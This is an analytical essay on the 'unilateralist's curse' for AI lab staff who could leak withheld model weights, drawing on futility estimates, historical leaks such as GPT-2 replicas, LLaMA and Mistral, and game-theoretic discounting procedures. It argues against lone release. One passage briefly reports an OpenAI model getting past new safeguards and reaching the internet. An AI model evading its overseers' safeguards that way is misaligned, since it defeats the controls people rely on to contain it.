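For a staff member who could release a withheld model, whether withholding it is futile depends on whether similar weights will become public anyway. People who call a pause futile often mean that rivals would carry on training. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But rivals could keep training, and even overtake the lab, without publishing any weights.

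Alexander's estimate also concerns training. He thinks that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and that even this would require keeping its staff and computing power from its rivals. He expects the staff and computing power to go to competitors instead, so the leading project might even speed up. This is a blogger's judgment, not a calculation, though the mechanism is plausible. The estimate applies to a company that stops developing AI, whereas a lab that withholds one model keeps its researchers and computers. If an employee published the weights, the lab's rivals would also get a finished model.

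There is a better argument for futility. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are seldom more than six months to a year behind, and the Center for AI Safety notes that many of the best ones are open. On that estimate, the public might have weights as good as today's best launched model within about a year. A withheld model may take longer to match, since the labs' unreleased models are reportedly far ahead of their launched ones.

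The answer depends a lot on what "soon" means. Suppose an equally capable public model has the same chance of appearing each month until it does, and the average wait is a year. The chance that it appears is then 39% within six months and 63% within a year. It reaches 90%, the break-even point in the earlier example, only after 2.3 years. A holder with good reason to think that rivals are never more than a year behind could be more confident than these figures allow. But if a year counts as "soon", the holder must also count the harm done during that year, which the simple formula leaves out.

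Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that the futility of withholding a model also differs from one group to another. Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders, who use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. Withholding delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A state agency might steal a model or copy one by training on its answers, whereas a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't do either. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives the adversaries an advantage over the people it was supposed to protect.

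In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance, so a release gives them nearly the full capability. A holder might be right that secrecy hardly hinders China and still do great harm by publishing, because the model would reach thousands of people who could never otherwise have obtained it.

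Commey then compares four policies:

- controlled access through the company's servers or to approved users
- early access for selected defenders, followed by a public release
- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

He ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities. When he widened or narrowed the ranges of his assumptions, the share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%.

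An employee who doubts a pause can fairly use this in an internal argument, because it shows that keeping a model under control isn't automatically safest. The case is stronger against withholding a model from everyone outside the lab, since even Commey's controlled access lets some defenders use it. But this doesn't support an employee acting alone to publish the weights. A lone holder cannot organise early access for defenders, and is in a poor position to test whether the safeguards would hold up once the weights are public. The result would probably fall between the two kinds of immediate publication. In the baseline, immediate publication with safeguards does better than controlled access, while immediate publication with minimal restrictions does worst.

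Even a short delay can be useful. Alexander recalls people arguing in 2023 that a pause would be most useful once AI was good enough to help with safety research, when even six months would help a lot. He thinks AI has now reached that point. Commey's model measures the value of a delay by the chance that selected defenders get their protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With the model's baseline rates, this chance is 42% if the defenders have three months, 60% with six months and 70% with a year, so much of the benefit comes early. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, the chance can be as low as 11% even with a full year. A delay has no value on this measure unless somebody is using the withheld AI model to prepare.

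OpenAI's two-week pause in August is a mixed example of what delay can achieve. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, but in September one of its models got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. The pause provided some protection but not enough, which supports a longer delay at least as much as it supports the view that delay is useless.

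### Which assumptions hold

The assumption that one person could release a withheld model alone is unproven for any particular lab. It is plausible, given how cautiously Anthropic describes its protection against insiders, but recent restrictions have probably reduced the number of people who could do so. If no one at a lab can, the formula gives a risk of zero regardless of the other assumptions.

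It is reasonable to assume that most of the staff who have dissented openly acted in good faith, but not that the insiders whom prosecutors have charged did. The charged insiders' cases add to the risk of losing the weights, but add little to the risk that the formula measures. The formula also assumes that everyone who has access to the weights and is convinced they should be released will release them. This is almost certainly false, and correcting it lowers the estimated risk more than any other correction in this section. The evidence that staff are cautious probably lowers the estimate further, though it comes from people who chose to sign or speak out and may not be typical.

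Staff members' errors are not independent, which can raise or lower the risk of a release. Shared error lowers the risk when many people could release the model, provided it replaces individual error rather than adding to it. A shared belief that one lab's restraint is pointless raises the risk. Of all the ways the assumptions fail, this is the most likely to make the formula underestimate the risk.

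Futility is a reasonable argument about training but a weak reason to publish weights. Estimates above 0.9 are hard to justify unless a public rival is imminent. If the true figure is well below 0.7, fewer holders will reach 0.9 by mistake, and those who do will cause more harm by acting. Together, these corrections suggest that the basic formula overstates the risk at most labs, perhaps by a lot. It could still understate the risk at a lab with many holders who have all heard from management that slowing down unilaterally achieves nothing.

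## Examining past releases against the theory

Real cases, unlike the invented figures, give some evidence of whether sincere people with access behave as the theory expects. Six come close enough to be useful: an atomic spy in 1944, four AI models whose weights became public between 2019 and 2024, and the departure of three people from OpenAI in October 2026. In each case, it matters how many people could have acted, what the person who acted believed, what the others believed, whether the motive was the common good, and what happened afterward.

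The outcome of a past release is the poorest guide to whether the theory is right, because one case can't prove or refute a theory about how often harmful actions happen.

### Theodore Hall and the American bomb

Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He arrived in January 1944, after the bomb project had hired him at 18, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. His wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, said that by October he had decided to pass information to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*, he handed over details of the implosion bomb, the design used against Nagasaki, and of several processes for purifying plutonium.

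When his wife asked him for his reasons in 1947, Hall told her he had feared that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and that, if it alone had nuclear weapons, it might dictate to everyone else. He gave a similar explanation in 1997 in written statements for a book about him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he did not admit to any specific act of espionage but made clear that he had believed at the time that the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb. Hall and his wife both had reason to present his motive favourably, though their accounts agree.

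Hall committed espionage, but his stated motive fits the theory. He said he helped a government because he thought everyone would be better off, which is not why most spies do it.

It is not clear how many people at Los Alamos knew enough to do what Hall did, but at least two others, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. A historian writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Fuchs's colleagues were completely unprepared for the news that he was a spy. According to Spartacus Educational, Hall seems to have been the first of the two to pass on secrets from Los Alamos. But because Fuchs passed on secrets too, Hall's silence could not have kept the Soviet Union uninformed for long.

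The views of the other scientists are harder to establish. Most are not known to have passed on secrets, but they did not necessarily disagree with Hall. Some may have shared his fear of an American monopoly on nuclear weapons and still felt bound to secrecy, like AI staff who believe a withheld model should be released but would not release it themselves.

The FBI began pursuing Hall in 1950 but never arrested him. The American nuclear monopoly ended, as he had wanted. Whether this made the world safer depends on what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly, which nobody can observe. His case is therefore an example of one person overriding a collective decision for the sake of the common good, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to do so.

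Bostrom and colleagues describe another physicist of the period, Joseph Rotblat, who came to doubt the estimates he had acted on. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. By the time he left the American-led Manhattan Project, he believed he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb.

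Hall and Rotblat both relied on forecasts about governments, which their knowledge of physics could not help them make. A staff member who releases a model because they think withholding it is probably futile has a similar problem. They are forecasting what other companies will publish, and skill at building models helps with that only to a limited extent.

### GPT-2 and the people who rebuilt it

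OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce disinformation, so it published a small version first and planned to release larger ones in stages. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Outsiders then trained their own copies. Any of them could undo the staged release by publishing a comparable model, even without holding OpenAI's weights.

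According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a model of the largest size, but this restraint could easily have failed. If there were six groups and each independently had a one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so was 74%.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, was one of the people who rebuilt the model. In June he wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, under the name ConnorJL, that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly with free computing power from Google.

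Leahy's motives were mixed. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and reports that Leahy assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Leahy also said that OpenAI's warnings had made the project more attractive, because it was "much cooler to do something scary". The basic theory takes the number of people who can act as given, but the decision to withhold the model encouraged at least one more person to acquire that ability.

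Leahy then spoke to Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, who described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after a call with a researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Buck did not think that publishing this model would do much direct harm, but he hoped that OpenAI's caution would become the norm before anyone built later, far more dangerous systems. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm, so he kept his model private.

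Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, gives a similar reason for OpenAI's original decision. When the company's researchers looked at GPT-2, they also saw "all the successors to it" that they could build by making it larger.

Buck identified a harm that the earlier formula for the value of release leaves out. If a norm of caution is worth having, breaking it can do damage even when an equally capable model is certain to appear next month.

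With OpenAI's help, Leahy learned that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. He reported in an *Addendum* to his posts that it scored about 44, 109 and 202 on three tests where lower is better, against 19, 9 and 37 for GPT-2. He admitted that he had acted rashly and had not taken the time to evaluate the model properly. He had been ready to publish a model he had badly misjudged, though in this instance the mistake would have made the release less harmful than people feared.

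Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica on 22 August. According to Shevlane, it generally scored slightly worse on tests than OpenAI's largest model but better than the second largest. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000. They argued that many people could do the same, and that large models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. They therefore justified the release as serving the common good, partly on the grounds that withholding the model was futile.

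Their argument was incomplete, because a group able to rebuild a model may not be willing to publish it. Several groups had already rebuilt GPT-2 without publishing the result. Even so, the forecast was roughly right. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, as it had said it planned to. If the Brown release did not influence either decision, it brought public access forward by a few weeks.

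But it probably did influence later releases. In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model designed to generate fake news. The team released it in September, arguing that other large models were already public. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models had also contributed to OpenAI's decision, although *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company had continued with its original plan. The basic formula assumes that everyone judges independently, but each publication gave the remaining teams a good reason to raise their futility estimates.

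GPT-2 also offers some evidence about willingness to act, the hardest input to measure. Besides Leahy and the Brown, Salesforce and Grover teams, the Israeli company AI21 Labs doubted the case for holding back. It thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed its release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Of these five, three published a large model before OpenAI did. That is far above the 1% of convinced holders in the earlier example, but the comparison is weak because these teams had built their own models and publishing them was normal in their field, so they risked far less than an employee who published a lab's weights. The sample is also tiny, and the five teams are well known partly because some of them published.

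Google, their sponsor, had more commercial motives. Leahy and the Brown, Salesforce and Grover teams all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's chips, because at first they were by far the easiest way to train such a model.

The staged release gained some time. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. In a November review, OpenAI found that the large volume of machine-written disinformation that people had feared had not yet appeared. The Brown release shows how one team can override everyone else's caution, but it is not a clear example of harm.

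### Copies held by partners, researchers and customers

Companies also create holders deliberately when they give other organisations a copy of a model. Several organisations developed Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of a Munich university led the work, with support from Stability's team and others.

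In 2022 Runway published version 1.5, which Stability AI had not released. Stability asked Hugging Face, the website hosting the files, to remove them. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, explained that Stability had called the publication a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability withdrew its request, and in a later document listed version 1.5 simply as a model Runway had released.

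At least two organisations could have published the model, and the more willing one released it. This resembles the curse, but it is unclear whether they disagreed about the common good. Some people in the discussion guessed that Stability was delaying to make abusive images harder to produce. If so, the case fits the curse fairly closely, but if Stability was mainly protecting its property or its timetable, this was an ordinary business dispute. Runway's chief executive wrote about the company's mission and its part in the original research, but not about the risks. The previous version was already public, so the release probably added little harm.

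Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon spread to people it had not approved. Nobody can judge the motive without knowing who first passed the files on. But the case shows how quickly sharing can increase the number of people who hold the weights. Suppose each approved person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. Vetting can lower the chance for each person, but a tenfold increase in approvals can easily outweigh that reduction.

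A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in 2024, on a smaller scale. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee had leaked a compressed copy containing a watermark, a hidden mark meant to identify it. Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it still did very well in tests and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

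One person was again enough to release the model, this time someone who did not work for the company that had trained it. But Mensch's word for this person, "over-enthusiastic," could describe someone who thought the public deserved the model or someone who just wanted to show it off. Mensch also did not suggest that the release was dangerous. The theory concerns people who misjudge whether an action is harmful, and there is little sign that anyone involved considered whether this release was.

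### The departures from OpenAI in October 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that two of the three people who left OpenAI in October were safety researchers and the third managed a research programme. They allegedly gave company details to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, but they dispute its account.

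The three allegedly shared information rather than weights, and what the reports describe would not have let anyone run an OpenAI model. OpenAI could also still ask the testing group to keep the details confidential.

If the allegation is true and the three wanted to improve safety, as they say, then the case shows that staff with sincere motives will sometimes break a lab's rules even when their jobs are at stake. But they were pressing for more outside scrutiny of AI, and OpenAI had promised to let outside groups test its models sooner. Someone could approve of everything they are accused of and still strongly oppose publishing a withheld model.

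### Which cases fit the curse

| Case | Could several have acted alone? | Was the motive the common good? | Did others hold back because they feared harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 1944 | Yes | Yes, by his own account | Unknown | Fits in motive, but he told one government, not the public |
| Brown replica of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Largely | Some did | Best fit, though serious harm did not appear |
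| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Resembles it |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Resembles it |
| Mistral, 2024 | Probably | Unknown | No sign of it | Resembles it |
| OpenAI departures, 2026 | Probably | Possibly | Unknown | Outside it, since no weights were involved |

None of these cases involves a frontier lab employee publishing a withheld model out of conviction, which is the central event when the theory is applied to AI labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts of model weights, which is some evidence that such releases are rare. But a count of thefts could miss them, because most lab employees who have the weights would have legitimate access, as the Mistral customer's employee apparently did.

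Leahy's decision is missing from the table because he released nothing, but it is also useful evidence. He was about to act alone, he asked for objections in public, and two conversations were enough to change the outcome. The Brown students had emailed GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not discuss their plan with OpenAI's policy team. Leahy was unusually ready to be persuaded, so a phone call might not have stopped the students, but it would have taken little effort to try.

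In every AI case where the publisher's identity or employer is known, the publisher worked outside the organisation withholding the model. A lab that counts only its own staff may therefore miss some holders. It should also count partners, testers and customers if they have a copy of the weights and one of their employees could publish it alone. People who might train an equivalent model should not be counted as holders, but they affect the futility estimate.

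### How remembered cases can mislead

People who defend acting alone can point to famous dissenters who turned out to be right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures because they were more extreme, even if they were less frequent.

This effect could be large. Suppose 100 people act alone, and 10 do great good while 90 do moderate harm. If historians record all 10 successes but only one failure in ten, the record will contain 10 successes and 9 failures. Acting alone will seem to work slightly more than half the time, although it worked one time in ten. These numbers are invented, and the record could instead overstate failures in a field where disasters attract more attention than successes. Either way, counting famous cases is a poor way to estimate how often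 lone dissenters are right.

Restraint is even less visible. OpenAI mentioned more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the ones that published are much better known than the ones that did not. A group that rebuilds a model and decides against publishing it may leave no public trace. A record made up mostly of releases therefore exaggerates how often people who can act alone choose to do so. Secret disclosures distort the record in the opposite direction. Hall, for example, did not speak publicly about his part until more than 50 years later.

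GPT-2 became public without the disaster that some people feared, but it was weak by today's standards. Its harmless release is therefore little evidence that labs exaggerate the risks of models that can break into computer systems. Newer models may also be harder to copy. Students could replicate GPT-2 with a sponsor's help, but Shevlane notes that its successor, GPT-3, required about ten times as much computing power to train.

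Even the people involved did not settle on one lesson from the episode. Leahy, who had kept his replica private to protect a norm of caution, later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that published language models. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that keeping the technology away from selected people was "just infeasible" and that delaying releases would not protect society from manipulation. This is the futility argument, which Leahy had earlier set aside.

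## Discounting one's own confident verdict

Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private because two people argued with him. A lab employee who could release a withheld model may have nobody to argue with, or may have heard every argument and still be sure that withholding it is a mistake. They can still correct their verdict alone by asking what it would mean if everyone else who could release the model had decided not to.

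### The procedure

Bostrom and colleagues describe this as one way of following the principle of conformity. For a holder, it comes down to five steps:

1. Estimate the value of releasing the model, and write the estimate down.
2. Imagine the decisive case, in which no other holder releases it.
3. Ask what the other holders' inaction implies about their estimates.
4. Revise the first estimate in the light of that.
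5. Compare the result with a threshold chosen before starting.

In the second step, the holder should decide as if everybody else will hold back, even though the holder usually doesn't know what they will do. If somebody else is going to release the model anyway, the holder's choice makes no difference.

The earlier example, in which release broke even at a futility estimate of 0.9, shows how large the revision can be. Suppose one of 100 holders estimates futility at 0.95, which makes release worth +0.5. As before, the highest of the 100 estimates is typically about 0.25 too high. If this holder's estimate is the highest, and they have no other information about the true figure, their best guess should be 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which makes release worth −2.

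With only 10 holders, the typical excess is 0.15, so the revised figure is 0.80 and release is worth −1. In both cases the holder starts out convinced and, without hearing any new argument about the model, ends up well below the threshold.

The calculation depends mostly on the third step, in which the others' inaction is taken to mean that their estimates were lower. That inference is sound only if they would have acted on higher estimates.

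### Bid shading and the optimal thresholds

Bidders can counter the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimates suggest, which economists call bid shading. A company that thinks an oil field is worth $100 million should work out what the field is likely to be worth if its bid wins, perhaps $80 million, and base its bid on that lower figure. A company that does this consistently will lose more auctions but stop overpaying for the fields it wins.

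Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much holders should discount their estimates in one simple case. The initiative's true value is drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so before anyone looks into it, it is as likely to be good as bad. Each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent error with the same average and standard deviation. Everyone knows this, and each person acts only if their estimate is above a threshold that is the same for everyone.

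Someone who is the only person able to act should do so on any estimate above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. An estimate of exactly 1 suggests a clear benefit by itself, but in a group of four, learning that the other three people's estimates were below 1 cancels that benefit out.

If the true value is −1, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four holders releases the model from 49.9% to 8.8%, because a holder would now have to overestimate the value by more than 2 to release it. But if the true value is +1, the higher threshold raises the chance that all four wrongly hold back from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 16.

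The thresholds depend on assumptions, two of which are doubtful for a withheld model. The first is that release is as likely to be good as bad before anyone examines it. If the average for models of this kind were −1 instead of zero, even a sole holder would need an estimate above 1. The second is that colleagues also discount their estimates. If one of two holders naively acts on any positive estimate, that holder's inaction means their estimate was below zero, which is stronger evidence against release than an estimate below 0.54. The other holder's threshold is then about 0.84. A holder who thinks colleagues are less careful should therefore be more cautious, provided those colleagues would act on what they believe.

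### A yes-or-no version with 15 holders

The reasoning is easier to follow if each holder has an opinion for or against release instead of a numerical estimate. Suppose there are 15 holders, and each is right 75% of the time, whether release would be good or harmful. Release is equally likely to be good or harmful at the start, and the harm in one case would be as large as the benefit in the other. Release is then worthwhile if it is more than 50% likely to be good.

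If release would be harmful, all 15 have to recognise this for the model to stay private. The chance of that is 0.75^15, or 1.3%. So if they all act on their own view, somebody releases the model 98.7% of the time.

Suppose one holder in this group is convinced that release would be good, and the other 14 stay silent. If those 14 act on their own views, they must all think release harmful. Each opinion changes the odds by a factor of three. With one opinion in favour and 14 against, the odds against release being good are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, so a rational holder would not release the model.

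So acting on one's own view is not an equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Anyone who noticed that the others were acting on their own views would do better to stop acting on theirs.

A rule of never acting is unstable. If all 15 holders follow it, they stay silent whatever they think, so their silence is no evidence about the model. The convinced holder then returns to a 75% belief that release is good, with no evidence against it, and should act. But if everyone reasons this way, silence becomes informative again and the argument starts over.

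The solution is for convinced holders to act only some of the time. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) developed the underlying model for juries, and the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applied it to the curse. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can prevent a conviction alone, much as any holder can release a model alone. In the version with 15 holders, unconvinced holders never act and convinced ones act about 15% of the time. At that rate, seeing that 14 colleagues haven't acted lowers a convinced holder's belief from 75% to exactly 50%, so the holder has no reason to prefer either choice.

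| What all 15 holders do | Chance of release if it is harmful | Chance of no release if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act whenever convinced | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion |
| Act about 15% of the time when convinced | 43% | 18% |
| Never act | 0% | 100% |

Rational holders are therefore much safer than naive ones, but still not very safe. A group of 15 releases a harmful model 43% of the time. A single holder with sole control would do so only 25% of the time, and a majority vote would do better still. This kind of rationality does stop the risk from climbing with the size of the group. With naive holders, the risk rises from 58% for three people to 98.7% for 15. With rational holders, it is 44% for three and 43% for 15, and it never falls below 42% however many more are added.

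The opposite mistake, keeping a good model private, becomes more common as the group grows. A good model stays private 11% of the time with three rational holders and 18% of the time with 15, and the rate approaches 19% in very large groups. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the counterpart in juries. They showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make both kinds of error likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the number of jurors.

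The 43% also depends on a harmful release doing no more harm than a good one does good. If the harm were one and a half times the benefit, release would be worthwhile only if it were at least 60% likely to be good. Convinced holders would then act about 9% of the time, and the chance of a harmful release would fall to 30%. If the harm were three times the benefit, the required probability would be 75%. A holder who is right 75% of the time would then do no net good on average by releasing the model, even if nobody else could release it. A ratio of three to one seems modest for a dangerous model whose weights nobody can recall.

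Nobody would want staff to decide at random whether to publish a frontier model. The mixed strategy is useful mainly for showing how much error remains when people reason perfectly but cannot talk to one another.

### What colleagues' silence is worth

So far, silence has been strong evidence because people who could release the model, and were convinced they should, often did. At a real lab, fear, the law or a promise would probably stop most of them, so their silence would be weak evidence of what they thought of the model.

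This calculation again uses the invented figure that only 1% of convinced holders would act. If release is good, a colleague has a 75% chance of being convinced, and so a 0.75% chance of acting and a 99.25% chance of staying silent. If release is harmful, the colleague has a 25% chance of being convinced, and so a 0.25% chance of acting and a 99.75% chance of staying silent. Each colleague's silence therefore multiplies the odds that release is good by 99.25/99.75, or about 0.995.

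The convinced holder's 75% belief is equivalent to odds of 3 to 1 in favour. Fourteen silent colleagues reduce the odds to 2.8 to 1, or about 74%. Five hundred reduce them to about 0.24 to 1, or about 20%. The table gives the resulting belief for other cases.

| Share of convinced colleagues who would act | 14 silent | 100 silent | 500 silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
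| 10% | 59% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 74% | 70% |

Only the inaction of other holders counts as evidence, because a colleague who could not release the model has not declined to do so. In a lab with thousands of employees and 15 holders, each holder can learn from the inaction of only 14 colleagues. This is one reason a lab's size is a poor guide to how far its holders should discount their views.

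The calculation also treats the colleagues' opinions as independent. If all 500 colleagues took their opinion from the same briefing, their silence would count about as much as one person's disagreement, and would lower the 75% belief to about 50%, not 20%. Partial overlap matters less. If the colleagues formed five groups of 100, each sharing one opinion, the belief would still fall to 22%, because 100 convinced people are much more likely than one to include somebody willing to act. If the holder's own opinion came from the same briefing as everyone else's, the colleagues would all be convinced too, and their silence would show only that they were unwilling to act.

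When holders are reluctant to release the model even if convinced they should, their silence reveals little about their judgment, but a harmful release is also less likely. If only 1% of convinced holders would act, a group of 15 has a 3.7% chance of making a harmful release, compared with 98.7% if all convinced holders would act. At the same 1% rate, the chance rises to 71% with 501 holders, and the silence of the other 500 is strong evidence against release. The procedure therefore gives a larger discount where the curse is stronger.

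In a small group of frightened colleagues, one unusually willing person learns almost nothing from the others' silence and remains 74% sure that release would be good. The procedure so far would let that person go ahead if the possible good and harm were equally large. Two other things should stop them. The first is the threshold. If a harmful release would do nine times as much damage as a good one would do good, they need to be at least 90% sure, and the others' silence can't raise their confidence to that level.

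The other is the lab's decision to withhold the model, which is an opinion from people who have usually seen the same test results. If the holder treats that decision as just one more independent judgment that is right 75% of the time, it cancels out their own and the odds return to even. With the 14 silent colleagues included, the belief is 48%. Management may have motives other than the common good. A company normally keeps its weights private for commercial reasons, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of danger. Cancelling a launch is better evidence because it costs the company revenue.

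Spoken opinions are also much better evidence than silence. If a colleague who is right 75% of the time honestly says that release would be harmful, the odds that it would be beneficial fall to a third of what they were. If only 1% of people who favored release would act on that view, it would take about 219 silent colleagues to lower the odds as much. One frank conversation with someone who already has access to the model is therefore more informative than trying to infer many colleagues' views from their inaction.

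In theory, such conversations should end in agreement. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and conclusions. They also point out that requiring identical starting assumptions is problematic. Two engineers may know the same facts about a model and still disagree about how soon a rival will publish because they began with different views of the industry. Each still has reason to be less certain because the other disagrees.

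### Whether people reason like this

The procedure is useful only if people can bring themselves to think this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, tested something very close to this. The experimenters put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence about a question resembling a defendant's guilt. Some groups needed a majority for the equivalent of a conviction, and others needed unanimity. Some groups also discussed the question before voting.

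Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. A vote to acquit matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, and in that case the others' evidence probably pointed to guilt. These participants let the implied opinions of others outweigh their own, as does a staff member who is convinced that a model should be released but holds back.

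The result is encouraging, but it concerns votes in small groups under rules set by the experimenters. A holder has no such rules and may not know that other holders exist. The theory also explained individual votes better than group decisions, and a release depends on the group's outcome. Someone who votes as the theory predicts has not necessarily followed its reasoning, since they might vote against their own evidence merely because they expect the others to know better.

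The oil industry provides evidence from real decisions. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied nine sales of drilling rights off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Companies bid for areas that nobody had drilled, using seismic surveys that different companies often interpreted differently. At least one company bid on 1,260 of the areas offered. Production records up to 1991 allowed the researchers to compare what companies paid with what the oil and gas turned out to be worth.

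The winners did well on average. In 1982 dollars, the average winning bid was $6.2 million, and the average area yielded $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. The 12 biggest bidders offered less than the value they could have expected, and bid less aggressively where more than six of them were potential competitors, as bidders would if they understood that winning against many rivals suggests they have overestimated the value. A model in which companies ignored this did not fit the data. Where competition was weaker, though, Hendricks and colleagues found signs that companies had overestimated the areas' value and bid too much.

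The average profit may exaggerate how cautious the bidders were. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s. The study valued all production at the prices of the year of sale, but higher prices could have led companies to extract more oil than they had planned when they bid.

The companies also had advantages that a holder lacks. They shared the cost of seismic surveys at about $2 million each, then typically spent another $500,000 to $1 million on closer study. They employed specialists to interpret the results and scouts to watch their rivals. They bid in many sales and learned within a few years whether an area they had won contained oil. A holder decides once, without a staff of analysts, and may never learn whether a decision against release was right. Individuals bidding in laboratory auctions are closer to the holder's position, and they have often suffered the winner's curse.

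Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the full method "might typically be infeasible". They write that human beings are at best approximately rational and have limited capacity for this sort of calculation. The value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number that can be compared with another. At an AI lab, a holder also needs to know roughly how many other holders there are, and may have no way to find out.

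### A rule that staff could follow

A lab can still get most of the benefit without asking anyone to calculate an optimal threshold. It could, for example, require a holder who concludes that a withheld model should be public to report that conclusion to somebody with authority over the decision, and not to act on it alone. The report would include the holder's estimate, the main reason for it and what evidence would change their mind. It would also include what the other holders might know or believe that this holder has missed, if all of them had considered releasing the model and declined.

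An engineer can use the question to account for the decisive case without any mathematics. "Nothing" is rarely a plausible answer, because colleagues working on security, biology or policy usually know things that the engineer does not.

This rule is a version of never acting, which failed for the 15 rational holders because they had no other way to get a good model released. Their silence meant losing every benefit permanently. Staff at a lab do have another way, because management can change its mind next month if somebody gives it a good reason. Delay still has a downside, and if management ignores every report, the rule becomes as bad as permanent silence.

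A lab could tell fairly early whether the rule was failing. The clearest sign would be reports in which the revised estimate always equals the first one. Some confident people will be right and should stay confident, but if 20 holders consider what their colleagues might know and none becomes less sure, they are probably completing the report without reconsidering their judgment. Changes to the threshold would be equally suspicious. Someone who began by requiring 90% certainty and settled for 80% after reaching 82% has chosen the threshold to suit the answer, which the procedure is meant to prevent by having them set it first.

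In a company where people are afraid to talk, holders may also naturally start to read silence as a sign that everyone privately agrees with them. On the assumptions used above, however, silence always lowers the chance that release is good, by a little or by a lot.

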